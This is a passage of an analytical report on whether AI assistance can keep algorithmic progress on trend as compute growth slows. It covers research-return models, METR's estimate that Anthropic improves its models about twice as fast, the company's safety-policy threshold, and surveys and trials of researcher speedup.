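The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that λ × (growth of effort) = β × (growth of A). Writing r for λ/β, algorithms then improve at r times the growth rate of research effort. The number r is the return to research effort: how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. Splitting effort into its two inputs gives the long-run rule, which Whitfill and colleagues derive in an appendix:

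algorithmic growth = r × [(1 − s) × growth of experiment compute + s × growth of labor].

Here s is labor's share, the exponent that Redwood Research puts at 0.55. All growth rates are log growth rates. Labor means effective labor, which is staff multiplied by the uplift from AI.

The rule depends on the growth rate of labor, not its level. If AI makes every researcher four times as productive and then stops improving, algorithms will be permanently better than they would have been without AI, but their long-run rate of improvement will be the same.

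### How fast the uplift has to grow

For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use a labor share of 0.67, a return of 0.95 and staff growing 1.6-fold a year. If experiment compute grows fourfold a year, like training compute, the old trend is

algorithmic growth = 0.95 × (0.33 × 1.386 + 0.67 × 0.470) = 0.73,

or 2.1-fold a year, and effective compute grows 8.3-fold. Once compute grows only 1.39-fold, algorithms have to improve 6.0-fold a year to hold that trend, which is 1.79 in log terms. Solving the rule for labor gives

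growth of labor = (1.79 ÷ 0.95 − 0.33 × 0.329) ÷ 0.67 = 2.65,

or about 14-fold a year. Staff growth supplies a factor of 1.6, so the uplift from AI has to grow about ninefold every year (own calculations).

The developer also needs an immediate jump when the slowdown begins. With these values and λ equal to one, the required uplift is 3.8 at the start, 34 after one year and about 300 after two (own calculations).

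With r = 2, the uplift has to grow only 3.7-fold a year. The reason is easier to see if the rule is rearranged:

log growth of uplift = lost compute growth × [1 ÷ (r × s) + (1 − s) ÷ s].

The first term in the brackets is the extra labor needed to find improvements faster as they get harder to find. In the OpenAI example, it multiplies the required uplift by 5.3 a year, or by only 2.2 if r = 2. The second term is the extra labor needed to replace the missing experiments, and it multiplies the required uplift by 1.7 a year whatever the value of r. The uplift would still have to grow by that factor each year even if ideas hardly got harder to find.

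Staff growth cancels out of the formula because it contributes equally before and after the slowdown. If the developer stopped hiring, AI would have to supply the whole 14-fold growth.

| Return r | Labor share s | Old algorithmic progress per year | Yearly growth of uplift, compute 4 → 1.39 | Yearly growth of uplift, compute 4 → 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 2.1-fold | 8.9-fold | 3.4-fold |
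| 1.42 | 0.67 | 3.0-fold | 5.1-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.7-fold | 3.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 1.25 | 0.55 | 3.0-fold | 11-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 2.8-fold | 250-fold | 23-fold |

All figures are this report's own calculations and assume that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. The second and fourth rows use the value of r that reproduces threefold algorithmic progress. The fourth also uses Redwood Research's exponents, so it is the closest match to the central case. In that row, the uplift starts at 3.4 and reaches about 38 after a year, compared with 8 when the calculation ignores that ideas get harder to find.

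The last row is there because the labor share of 0.67 looks like a mix-up. Whitfill and colleagues take the number from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where Ho and Whitfill use it as the share for experiment compute. Labor's share would then be 0.33. Both values lie near the ends of the range that Redwood Research considers plausible, but at 0.33 the required growth of 250-fold a year is unachievable.

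The staff figures also differ. Ho and Whitfill put the growth of OpenAI's staff at 2.3-fold a year. Using their figure changes the old rate of progress that the rule implies, but not how fast the uplift must grow.

In this model, better algorithms do not ease the shortage of experiments, even if they let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. With a fully offset slowdown, the number of experiments at a given capability would stay on its old trend. But algorithms would have provided extra experiments in the past too, so past progress had more help than the number of chips suggests, and the true return r must be lower. The lower r exactly cancels the gain from the extra experiments (own calculation, with r fitted to the same past growth in both cases).

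### How long a one-time speedup lasts

Suppose AI gives the developer in the OpenAI example an uplift of 3.8, exactly what it needs at the start, and then never improves. Algorithms at first improve 2.4 times as fast as before the slowdown. With λ = 1, this multiplier falls to 1.5 after six months and 1.1 after a year. After 15 months algorithms improve no faster than before the slowdown, and the multiplier keeps falling. In the long run the uplift leaves algorithms about 2.3 times as efficient as they would have been without it, but the slowdown in training compute alone puts the developer another factor of 2.88 behind its earlier trend every year (own calculations).

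The same delay helps the developer when growth in experiment compute slows, because research takes time to fall to its new long-run pace. Whitfill and colleagues note that algorithmic progress currently adjusts to a change in its inputs with a half-life of months, and they expect the adjustment to take slightly longer in a slowdown. They therefore leave the transition out of their forecasts.

The main model treats compute as the only research input. If algorithmic efficiency is initially tripling each year, λ = 1, and annual compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.39-fold, half of the drop in the pace of research happens within eight months. The log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls to 53% of its old value after one year, 39% after two, and eventually 24%. With λ = 0.6, the drop takes about two-thirds longer.

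| Time since compute growth slowed | Below trend if algorithms keep their pace | Below trend if research slows too | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.9-fold | 4.0-fold | 7 months |
| Three years | 24-fold | 123-fold | 23 months |

(These figures are our own calculations, and the delay applies to the third column.) In the first year, most of the shortfall comes directly from smaller training runs. By the third year, slower research has increased it by another factor of five. The effect on released models would come later still, because developers must first build the new methods into a training run and finish it.

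### If only compute matters

The main model of Whitfill and colleagues is the pessimistic end of this debate. It combines the relation between time horizon and effective compute, described earlier, with the Jones model, but leaves labor out of research effort altogether. Algorithmic growth is then r times the growth of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute keep constant shares of the total, everything on the right-hand side grows in proportion to compute, so that

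future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth).

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.39-fold, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to about 29, compared with 12 if algorithms kept improving at their old pace (own calculation). The model doesn't include labor, so no labor uplift can offset any of the slowdown.

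To estimate the past ratio, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025. They started with OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's spending data. To convert dollars into operations, they guessed which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them. Compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. OpenAI's spending projections stay close to the old trend until about 2028, so the delays they forecast build up only after that.

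Whitfill and colleagues' test on the Llama and Qwen models supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest version had less data for its size than a developer would normally choose. Correcting for this raises the share of variation explained by a single slope from 91% to 95%. A curve that flattens at high compute, which they use for their longer projected delays, fits slightly better, at 97%. But the test varies only training compute, so it cannot show whether better algorithms come from researchers or from chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that other theoretical models would pass it too.

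They leave labor out because compute may be the main bottleneck and because doing so keeps the formula simple. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a self-sustaining speedup from the start, and that the forecast holds only until one begins.

As a check, they added labor with the OpenAI values above. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The mix-up over labor's share hardly affects this result. If compute grew fourfold a year before the slowdown, the cut is 43% for a share of 0.67 and 47% for 0.33 (own calculation). However, the check keeps staff growing 1.6-fold a year and includes no AI labor, so it tests only whether ordinary hiring could offset the slowdown. If AI multiplies labor ninefold a year, the same equation gives a full offset.

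Newer data fit the proportional rule less well. Tadepalli cites METR's updated figures, in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute must have grown about 1.5 times as fast in log terms since 2023. The evidence on frontier training runs suggests that compute growth, if anything, slowed. The start of large-scale reinforcement learning may explain the faster doubling. If so, something other than more chips raised the horizon's growth rate, at least for a while, which the compute-only model doesn't allow.

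### Whether AI progress can supply the labor

A ninefold yearly rise in uplift would be large for an ordinary tool, but the uplift comes from the same models whose progress the developer is trying to maintain. In the OpenAI example, effective compute grows 8.3-fold a year, so the uplift has to roughly double each time effective compute doubles. The required rise per doubling is only 36% with r = 2, but almost fivefold with a labor share of 0.33 (own calculations).

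The easiest case to analyze is one where AI already does all the research labor. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets AI labor equal to compute multiplied by computational efficiency, since a developer whose models take half the compute to run can run twice as many. If the compute needed to run models falls as fast as the compute needed to train them, then labor in the OpenAI example grows 8.3-fold a year (1.39 × 6.0). The developer needs 14-fold growth to hold the trend, so progress settles at 56% of its old pace, compared with 34% if researchers get no help from AI (own calculations).

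Ord treats this count as something of a lower bound, because better algorithms can also make each AI researcher smarter. To close the gap, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to produce 1.3 doublings of AI labor instead of one (own calculation). Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that it produces about two. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. At two doublings, full automation would be more than enough to close the gap. With a labor share of 0.33, however, closing it would take 2.7 doublings, so the mix-up over this one parameter is enough to reverse the conclusion.

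### The self-sustaining condition

Most of the literature addresses a harder question, whether AI could speed up AI research indefinitely with no growth in compute. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy example to explain when this would happen. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the developer can run two AIs on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, the doublings all take the same time, which corresponds to r = 1.

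That version has labor as the only input. When experiments also matter and compute is fixed, only labor grows, so the condition becomes r × s > 1, where s is labor's share of research effort. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency produces x doublings of AI labor, the condition becomes r × s × x > 1.

Published estimates differ in which of these factors they include:

| Source | Estimate | Range | Multiplied by a labor share of 0.33 to 0.67 |
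|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from published papers | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's inputs | 0.95 | none given | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | already included |

(The last column is an own calculation from the central estimates, or from the range where there is none.)

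The data behind these numbers are thin. Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's value of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and from other values ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They argue that smarter models and better post-training could each as much as double the return. Ho and Whitfill base one estimate on a count of papers on language models, which omits much of the work inside companies, and the other on OpenAI's staff and compute, which omits everything the company learns from outside. To allow for fixed experiment compute, they divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below one.

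Davidson and Houlden begin with the same 1.4 and double it because more efficient training makes models more capable as well as cheaper. Gains from post-training bring the figure to 4. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for methods that work only on ever larger hardware, and finally to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. Each step is a judgment, and the order of magnitude of the result depends on all of them. Still, fixing the amount of compute removes more than half of the return in their estimate.

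Chan and colleagues also expect r to be lower when compute grows slowly, because some of the gains credited to research effort may have needed larger runs. A developer in a slowdown may therefore not get the same return as it did while its compute was quadrupling.

A full offset is easier to reach when compute growth slows than when compute stays fixed. If compute still grows 1.39-fold a year, that growth adds to both inputs to research, labor and compute, and the product r × s × x needs to reach only about 0.75 to 0.85 for a full offset, depending on r and s (own calculation). Davidson and Houlden put the chance of a product above one at about 60%. Under the same distribution, the chance of a product above 0.83 is about two-thirds (own calculation). Both probabilities rest on the assumptions that AI has already taken over the research and that labor and compute substitute for each other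 as in the Cobb-Douglas form.

If labor and compute substitute less easily than in the Cobb-Douglas form, scarce compute caps research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that acceleration with fixed compute is then possible only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone would already have produced an explosion, and they have not. If labor and compute substitute more easily than in the Cobb-Douglas form, the condition is the same as in the labor-only model, and s drops out.

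### Before AI does all the research

AI has not taken over all research tasks, and the ones left to people could hold up the rest. Tadepalli models this stage and finds that acceleration can sustain itself only if AI becomes efficient enough to supply ever more labor on the tasks it can do, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. If that share shrinks without the efficiency gains, a fixed amount of AI labor is spread over more and more tasks, and if it shrinks too slowly, people become the bottleneck.

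The compute that AI needs for a given task falls 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in log terms), while research staff grows about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing the first log rate by the second gives a return of 1.07, which only just meets the efficiency condition.

To estimate whether the second condition holds, Tadepalli combines the growth of the time horizon with the lengths of METR's test tasks, and infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate appears to meet the condition comfortably, but it assumes that METR's tasks resemble the work of AI researchers and that a task's length determines whether AI can do it.

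Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. The model also leaves out experiment compute. By this report's calculation, including it, with a labor share of 0.67 and experiment compute growing fourfold a year, would lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.6. That is too low even for a full offset, unless AI researchers also become considerably more capable.

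METR (2026) calls the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in economic models of AI improving itself. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing a more measurable quantity, how fast AI efficiency improves, would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration can sustain itself. Knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

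## The measured speedup of model progress at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff tried to measure directly how much AI was speeding up research overall at one company, Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic kept most of the important evidence out of the published version, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

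### Access and redactions

METR's study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's fuller list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of its speedup from AI, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the study.

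Anthropic could turn down requests for data and remove any non-public information from the text. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the case for them, and it reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Unfortunately, METR could not publicly describe its estimates of algorithmic progress, and the required multiplier depends on how fast that progress is.

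Even full publication might not have settled much. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, responded that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he also conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

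METR disclosed two other problems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### From a slope to a speedup

METR's public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index works like the capability score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's index are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch AI's.

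To detect an acceleration, one plots the scores of the company's best models against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. Then

overall speedup = slope of the later line ÷ slope of the earlier line.

The ratio doesn't depend on the units of the index, but it does require the index to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed for their score. If so, a doubling of the slope means that this logarithm grows twice as fast. If the old trend was fourfold compute growth and threefold algorithmic progress a year, a speedup of 1.9 would mean that effective compute now grows about 112-fold a year instead of twelvefold (own calculation).

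The later line depends heavily on unreleased models. METR dated each one by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts it on the same timeline as public models. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Such a jump would give the developer only a fixed lead, which a long slowdown in compute would use up.

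### The estimate and its spread

In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, give speedups between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption about difficulty matters because it determines how far apart tasks lie on the scale. If the hardest tasks lie far apart, a model that moves from one to another has gained a lot, and recent progress looks fast. Anthropic's benchmarks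 are also increasingly saturated, so fewer of them are useful for comparing the newest models.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives the two explanations METR considered. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and support the lower estimate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

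METR's overall judgment of a speedup of about two also draws on the redacted evidence. Most but not all of the team held it, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. With the round figures used above, effective compute would grow about 25-fold a year at 1.3 and about 1,700-fold at 3 (own calculation). The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can grade the result clearly. The speedup in the models' progress on open-ended work is unknown.

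The estimate may be too high. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR itself noted that Anthropic's models may be better suited to the benchmarks than to real work, and that the company's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR also thought the true speedup could be higher if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than the evidence showed.

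### How much of it is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The redacted data on training compute presumably support this, and arithmetic makes it plausible. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic progress is threefold, a developer would need 48-fold annual growth in training compute to double its pace through compute alone (own calculation: (4 × 3)² ÷ 3). Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations.

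With training compute excluded, the increase must come from better algorithms and data, and METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the extra pace is simply split in that proportion, AI alone would have raised the pace 1.8-fold, or between 1.24- and 2.6-fold over the range METR would find unsurprising (own calculation). EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also thinks that other factors contributed substantially when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

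AI may be speeding up progress by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR gave these estimates little weight. For now, AI mostly helps people do research. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

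### Anthropic's threshold

The size of the speedup also has consequences under Anthropic's own safety policy. The version in force since July 2026 defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" with two conditions, which Cotra sets out:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
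- This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code the company merged into production.

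The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody can measure the speedup precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

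In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and partly because it overlooked that research could accelerate substantially well before AI automates all of it.

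In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

It is less certain that the policy's conditions are met if they are read strictly. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow one for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so twice METR's baseline may be less than twice the policy's. But the second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's 80% goes well beyond that. The mention of "other inputs" is harder to deal with, because experiment compute is one of them.

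### Was it AI or more experiments?

On November 28, Tadepalli argued that AI's share of the acceleration is probably below half. The argument uses Redwood Research's exponents, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for experiment compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. Each chip available for experiments then becomes more valuable, because researchers have more ideas to test on it. If extra chips cost no more than before, the company should keep adding them until experiment compute has also grown K-fold. Research then goes

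K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast, and in log terms labor supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. AI then accounts for 44% of the acceleration, additional experiment compute for 36%, and other factors for the remaining 20%.

METR's exclusion of training compute doesn't answer this, because a company can run many more experiments without enlarging its main training runs. Some of the interviews fit Tadepalli's account well. One researcher told METR that ideas and compute had replaced code as the bottleneck. METR found no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, but Tadepalli thinks this is only because Anthropic can keep adding chips.

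Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiment compute and infers what the company did from what it had reason to do. This inference could fail in several ways. For example, extra chips may become more expensive, since Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training and customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold each time experiment compute doubled. If labor and compute are hard to substitute for each other, the share would stay below 75% even if the cost rose fourfold.

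Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. But for AI to get 80% of the credit, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because Anthropic constantly decides how to divide its compute.

AI's share also depends on the labor exponent. It falls below half only if the exponent is less than 0.625, and at 0.7, the top of the range Redwood Research considers plausible, it would be 56% (own calculations). Tadepalli argues that the true exponent is more likely to be lower than assumed than higher, because AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. With an exponent of one-third, which those spending shares roughly suggest, AI's share would be 27% (own calculation).

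METR may have counted the effects of extra experiments as effects of AI, because the chips to run them were worth adding only once AI had made researchers faster. Tadepalli considers this the charitable reading. Counting this way is reasonable for estimating what would have happened without AI, but it is wrong for a compute slowdown, in which the developer could keep its AI tools but could no longer add chips to match them.

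Suppose algorithmic research at Anthropic now goes three times as fast as before, the top of the range Cotra infers from METR's result. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend, AI must have raised labor 7.4-fold. If Anthropic scaled labor and experiment compute together, AI raised labor threefold, and experiment compute is three times its old trend. On the flat-spending path, experiment compute falls by a factor of 2.88 a year relative to that trend, so the extra compute would be gone after about a year. Research would then go about 1.9 times as fast as before (own calculations).

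In the Cobb-Douglas form, the drop would be just as large if AI labor had produced the whole speedup, because experiment compute would then fall below its old trend by the same factor. But a developer in a slowdown needs labor uplift to keep growing quickly, and an uplift that has already reached 7.4 is much better evidence that AI can supply this growth than an uplift of three. While compute is plentiful, doubling the uplift doubles the pace of research, because the company also doubles its experiments. Once the company can't double its experiments, doubling the uplift raises the pace by only 46%.

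If Tadepalli is right, past gains at Anthropic overstate what AI labor can achieve when chips are scarce. Tadepalli also concludes that legal limits on experiment compute would slow AI progress more than one would expect from METR's 80%. Anthropic could publish one series of numbers that would settle whether it scaled up its experiments.

### Other developers and reasoning models

If AI assistance explains the acceleration at Anthropic, other leading developers should show a similar acceleration, since they use similar tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for an acceleration across the industry. For each of four measures of capability, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

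Progress had clearly accelerated since 2023 on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across all three, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the test can't rule out that progress keeps getting faster.

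The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that developers have not trained for these conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Still, its result suggests that the acceleration in the other three measures may not extend to other kinds of tasks, because those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training.

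Epoch AI's data ended in April, too early to say much about a change in late 2025. Its later index scores illustrate how hard such a change is to see. The best score rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead. Dividing that year at three different record-setting models gives three different answers:

| Where the year is divided | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
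|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 7, 2025 | 8.5 | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 |

These are our own calculations from Epoch AI's published scores, and they use only the first and last scores in each period. Each score is uncertain by a few points, and moving the dividing line between the periods by two months is enough to turn a doubling into no change. METR's estimate is less fragile because its earlier period covers 19 months.

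Reasoning models could also explain Anthropic's acceleration without much help from AI doing research, as nostalgebraist proposed. The break in Anthropic's trend is visible in the public index too. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar break in 2024, because the agents were not good enough yet. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it also thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but they disagree about why progress is still fast a year later.

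The reasoning explanation would be bad news for a developer facing a slowdown in compute growth. The shift to reasoning models came with heavier use of reinforcement learning and with models that compute for longer on each problem, and both take chips. If the steeper trend depends on increasing them quickly, it will flatten when compute growth slows, even if the researchers' methods keep improving. More data should help distinguish the explanations. Anthropic's scores should stay on the new, steeper line if the cause was a one-time change in training methods, but the line should keep getting steeper if the cause is growing help from AI, at least until ideas or chips run short.

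## Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers

METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before is consistent with a labor uplift of 2 to 7, depending mainly on how many extra experiments the company ran. Several groups have tried to estimate the uplift more directly by surveying researchers, timing them, measuring how much code they write, or recording which tasks AI agents finish. Their results range from below 1 to 13, partly because they measure different things.

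### One working week, five answers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research separates labor uplift from three other quantities that people also call productivity gains: the extra staff that AI is worth, the time it saves on the work people do now, and the share of that work done by AI. An invented example shows how much they can differ. Before AI, a researcher spent 20 hours a week writing code and 20 on everything else. AI now makes coding eight times as fast but doesn't speed up the other work. The researcher still divides the week the same way, so code output rises eightfold. As in the earlier example with documents and pull requests, the value of a week's work is the square root of the product of code and other work.

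| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster would the researcher have to work without AI to produce the same value? (labor uplift) | 2.8 times |
| How many such researchers without AI would produce the same value? | 5.9 |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | 4.5 times |
| How much longer did an old week's work take before AI than it takes now? | 1.8 times |
| How much of the code does AI write? | up to 100% |

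(These are own calculations. The second row assumes that doubling the staff raises output by half.)

The third answer is high because this week's code would have taken 160 hours to write by hand. The last answer is the least informative about uplift, because AI could write all the code without making coding much faster if instructing it and checking its work took people as long as typing once did.

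### What Anthropic's staff report

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February 2026, Anthropic researchers estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median and 2.5 times at the mean. Fewer than 20 people answered, according to METR. For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that technical staff estimated their productivity uplift "relative to zero AI assistance" at a geometric mean of about four, with widely spread answers. METR describes this survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. By October, the informal polls that METR heard about had reached 12.

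These figures are hard to compare. Todd treats the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as a doubling, but this compares a median with a geometric mean. A geometric mean is never higher than an arithmetic mean, so the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was at most 2.5, and the increase was at least 1.6-fold (own calculation). The figure of 12 comes from a different kind of poll and refers to how fast people do their own work.

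METR suspects that people at Anthropic think of the tasks they do now (the third row of the table). In the invented example, if coding is g times as fast, this week's work would have taken (g + 1)/2 times as long without AI, while the labor uplift is √g. Survey answers of 2.5, 4 and 12 would then correspond to labor uplifts of 2.0, 2.6 and 4.8 (own calculations). This corrects only for the choice of tasks and assumes that people judge time accurately.

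Greenblatt guessed that the true labor uplift in April was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and labeled the guess as low in confidence and precision. The guess was based partly on Greenblatt's belief that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. Greenblatt's main complaint was that Anthropic had not published the question or any detail about how carefully people answered it.

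Todd bases his estimate, which he reports is similar to the AI Futures Project's, on what the models could do. Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing a 14-hour software task, but it reached 80% reliability only on one-hour tasks. Test tasks are also tidier than research. Todd infers that the model could automate less than half of a researcher's work, which would raise productivity less than twofold. But he notes that researchers can switch to projects that use a great deal of basic engineering. If they do, the share of their old work that AI can automate understates the gain.

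Anthropic's follow-ups give another reason for caution. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, employees credited it with several major research contributions. Anthropic looked into them and found that each was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic also asked 18 people about the model's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question's meaning with the respondents, as they had with the previous model.

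### Timing people at work

The best-known evidence that self-reports can be unreliable is a randomized trial METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

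Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the misjudgment is still relevant. These people were wrong about their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were equally wrong about Mythos Preview, their speedup would be 2.7-fold rather than fourfold, and the labor uplift, corrected for the choice of tasks, would be about 2.1 (own calculation). Kwa thinks part of the error came from inexperience with AI, which would not apply to people at Anthropic.

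METR started the second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), but neither result clearly differs from no effect. These cuts correspond to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast as without AI (own calculation).

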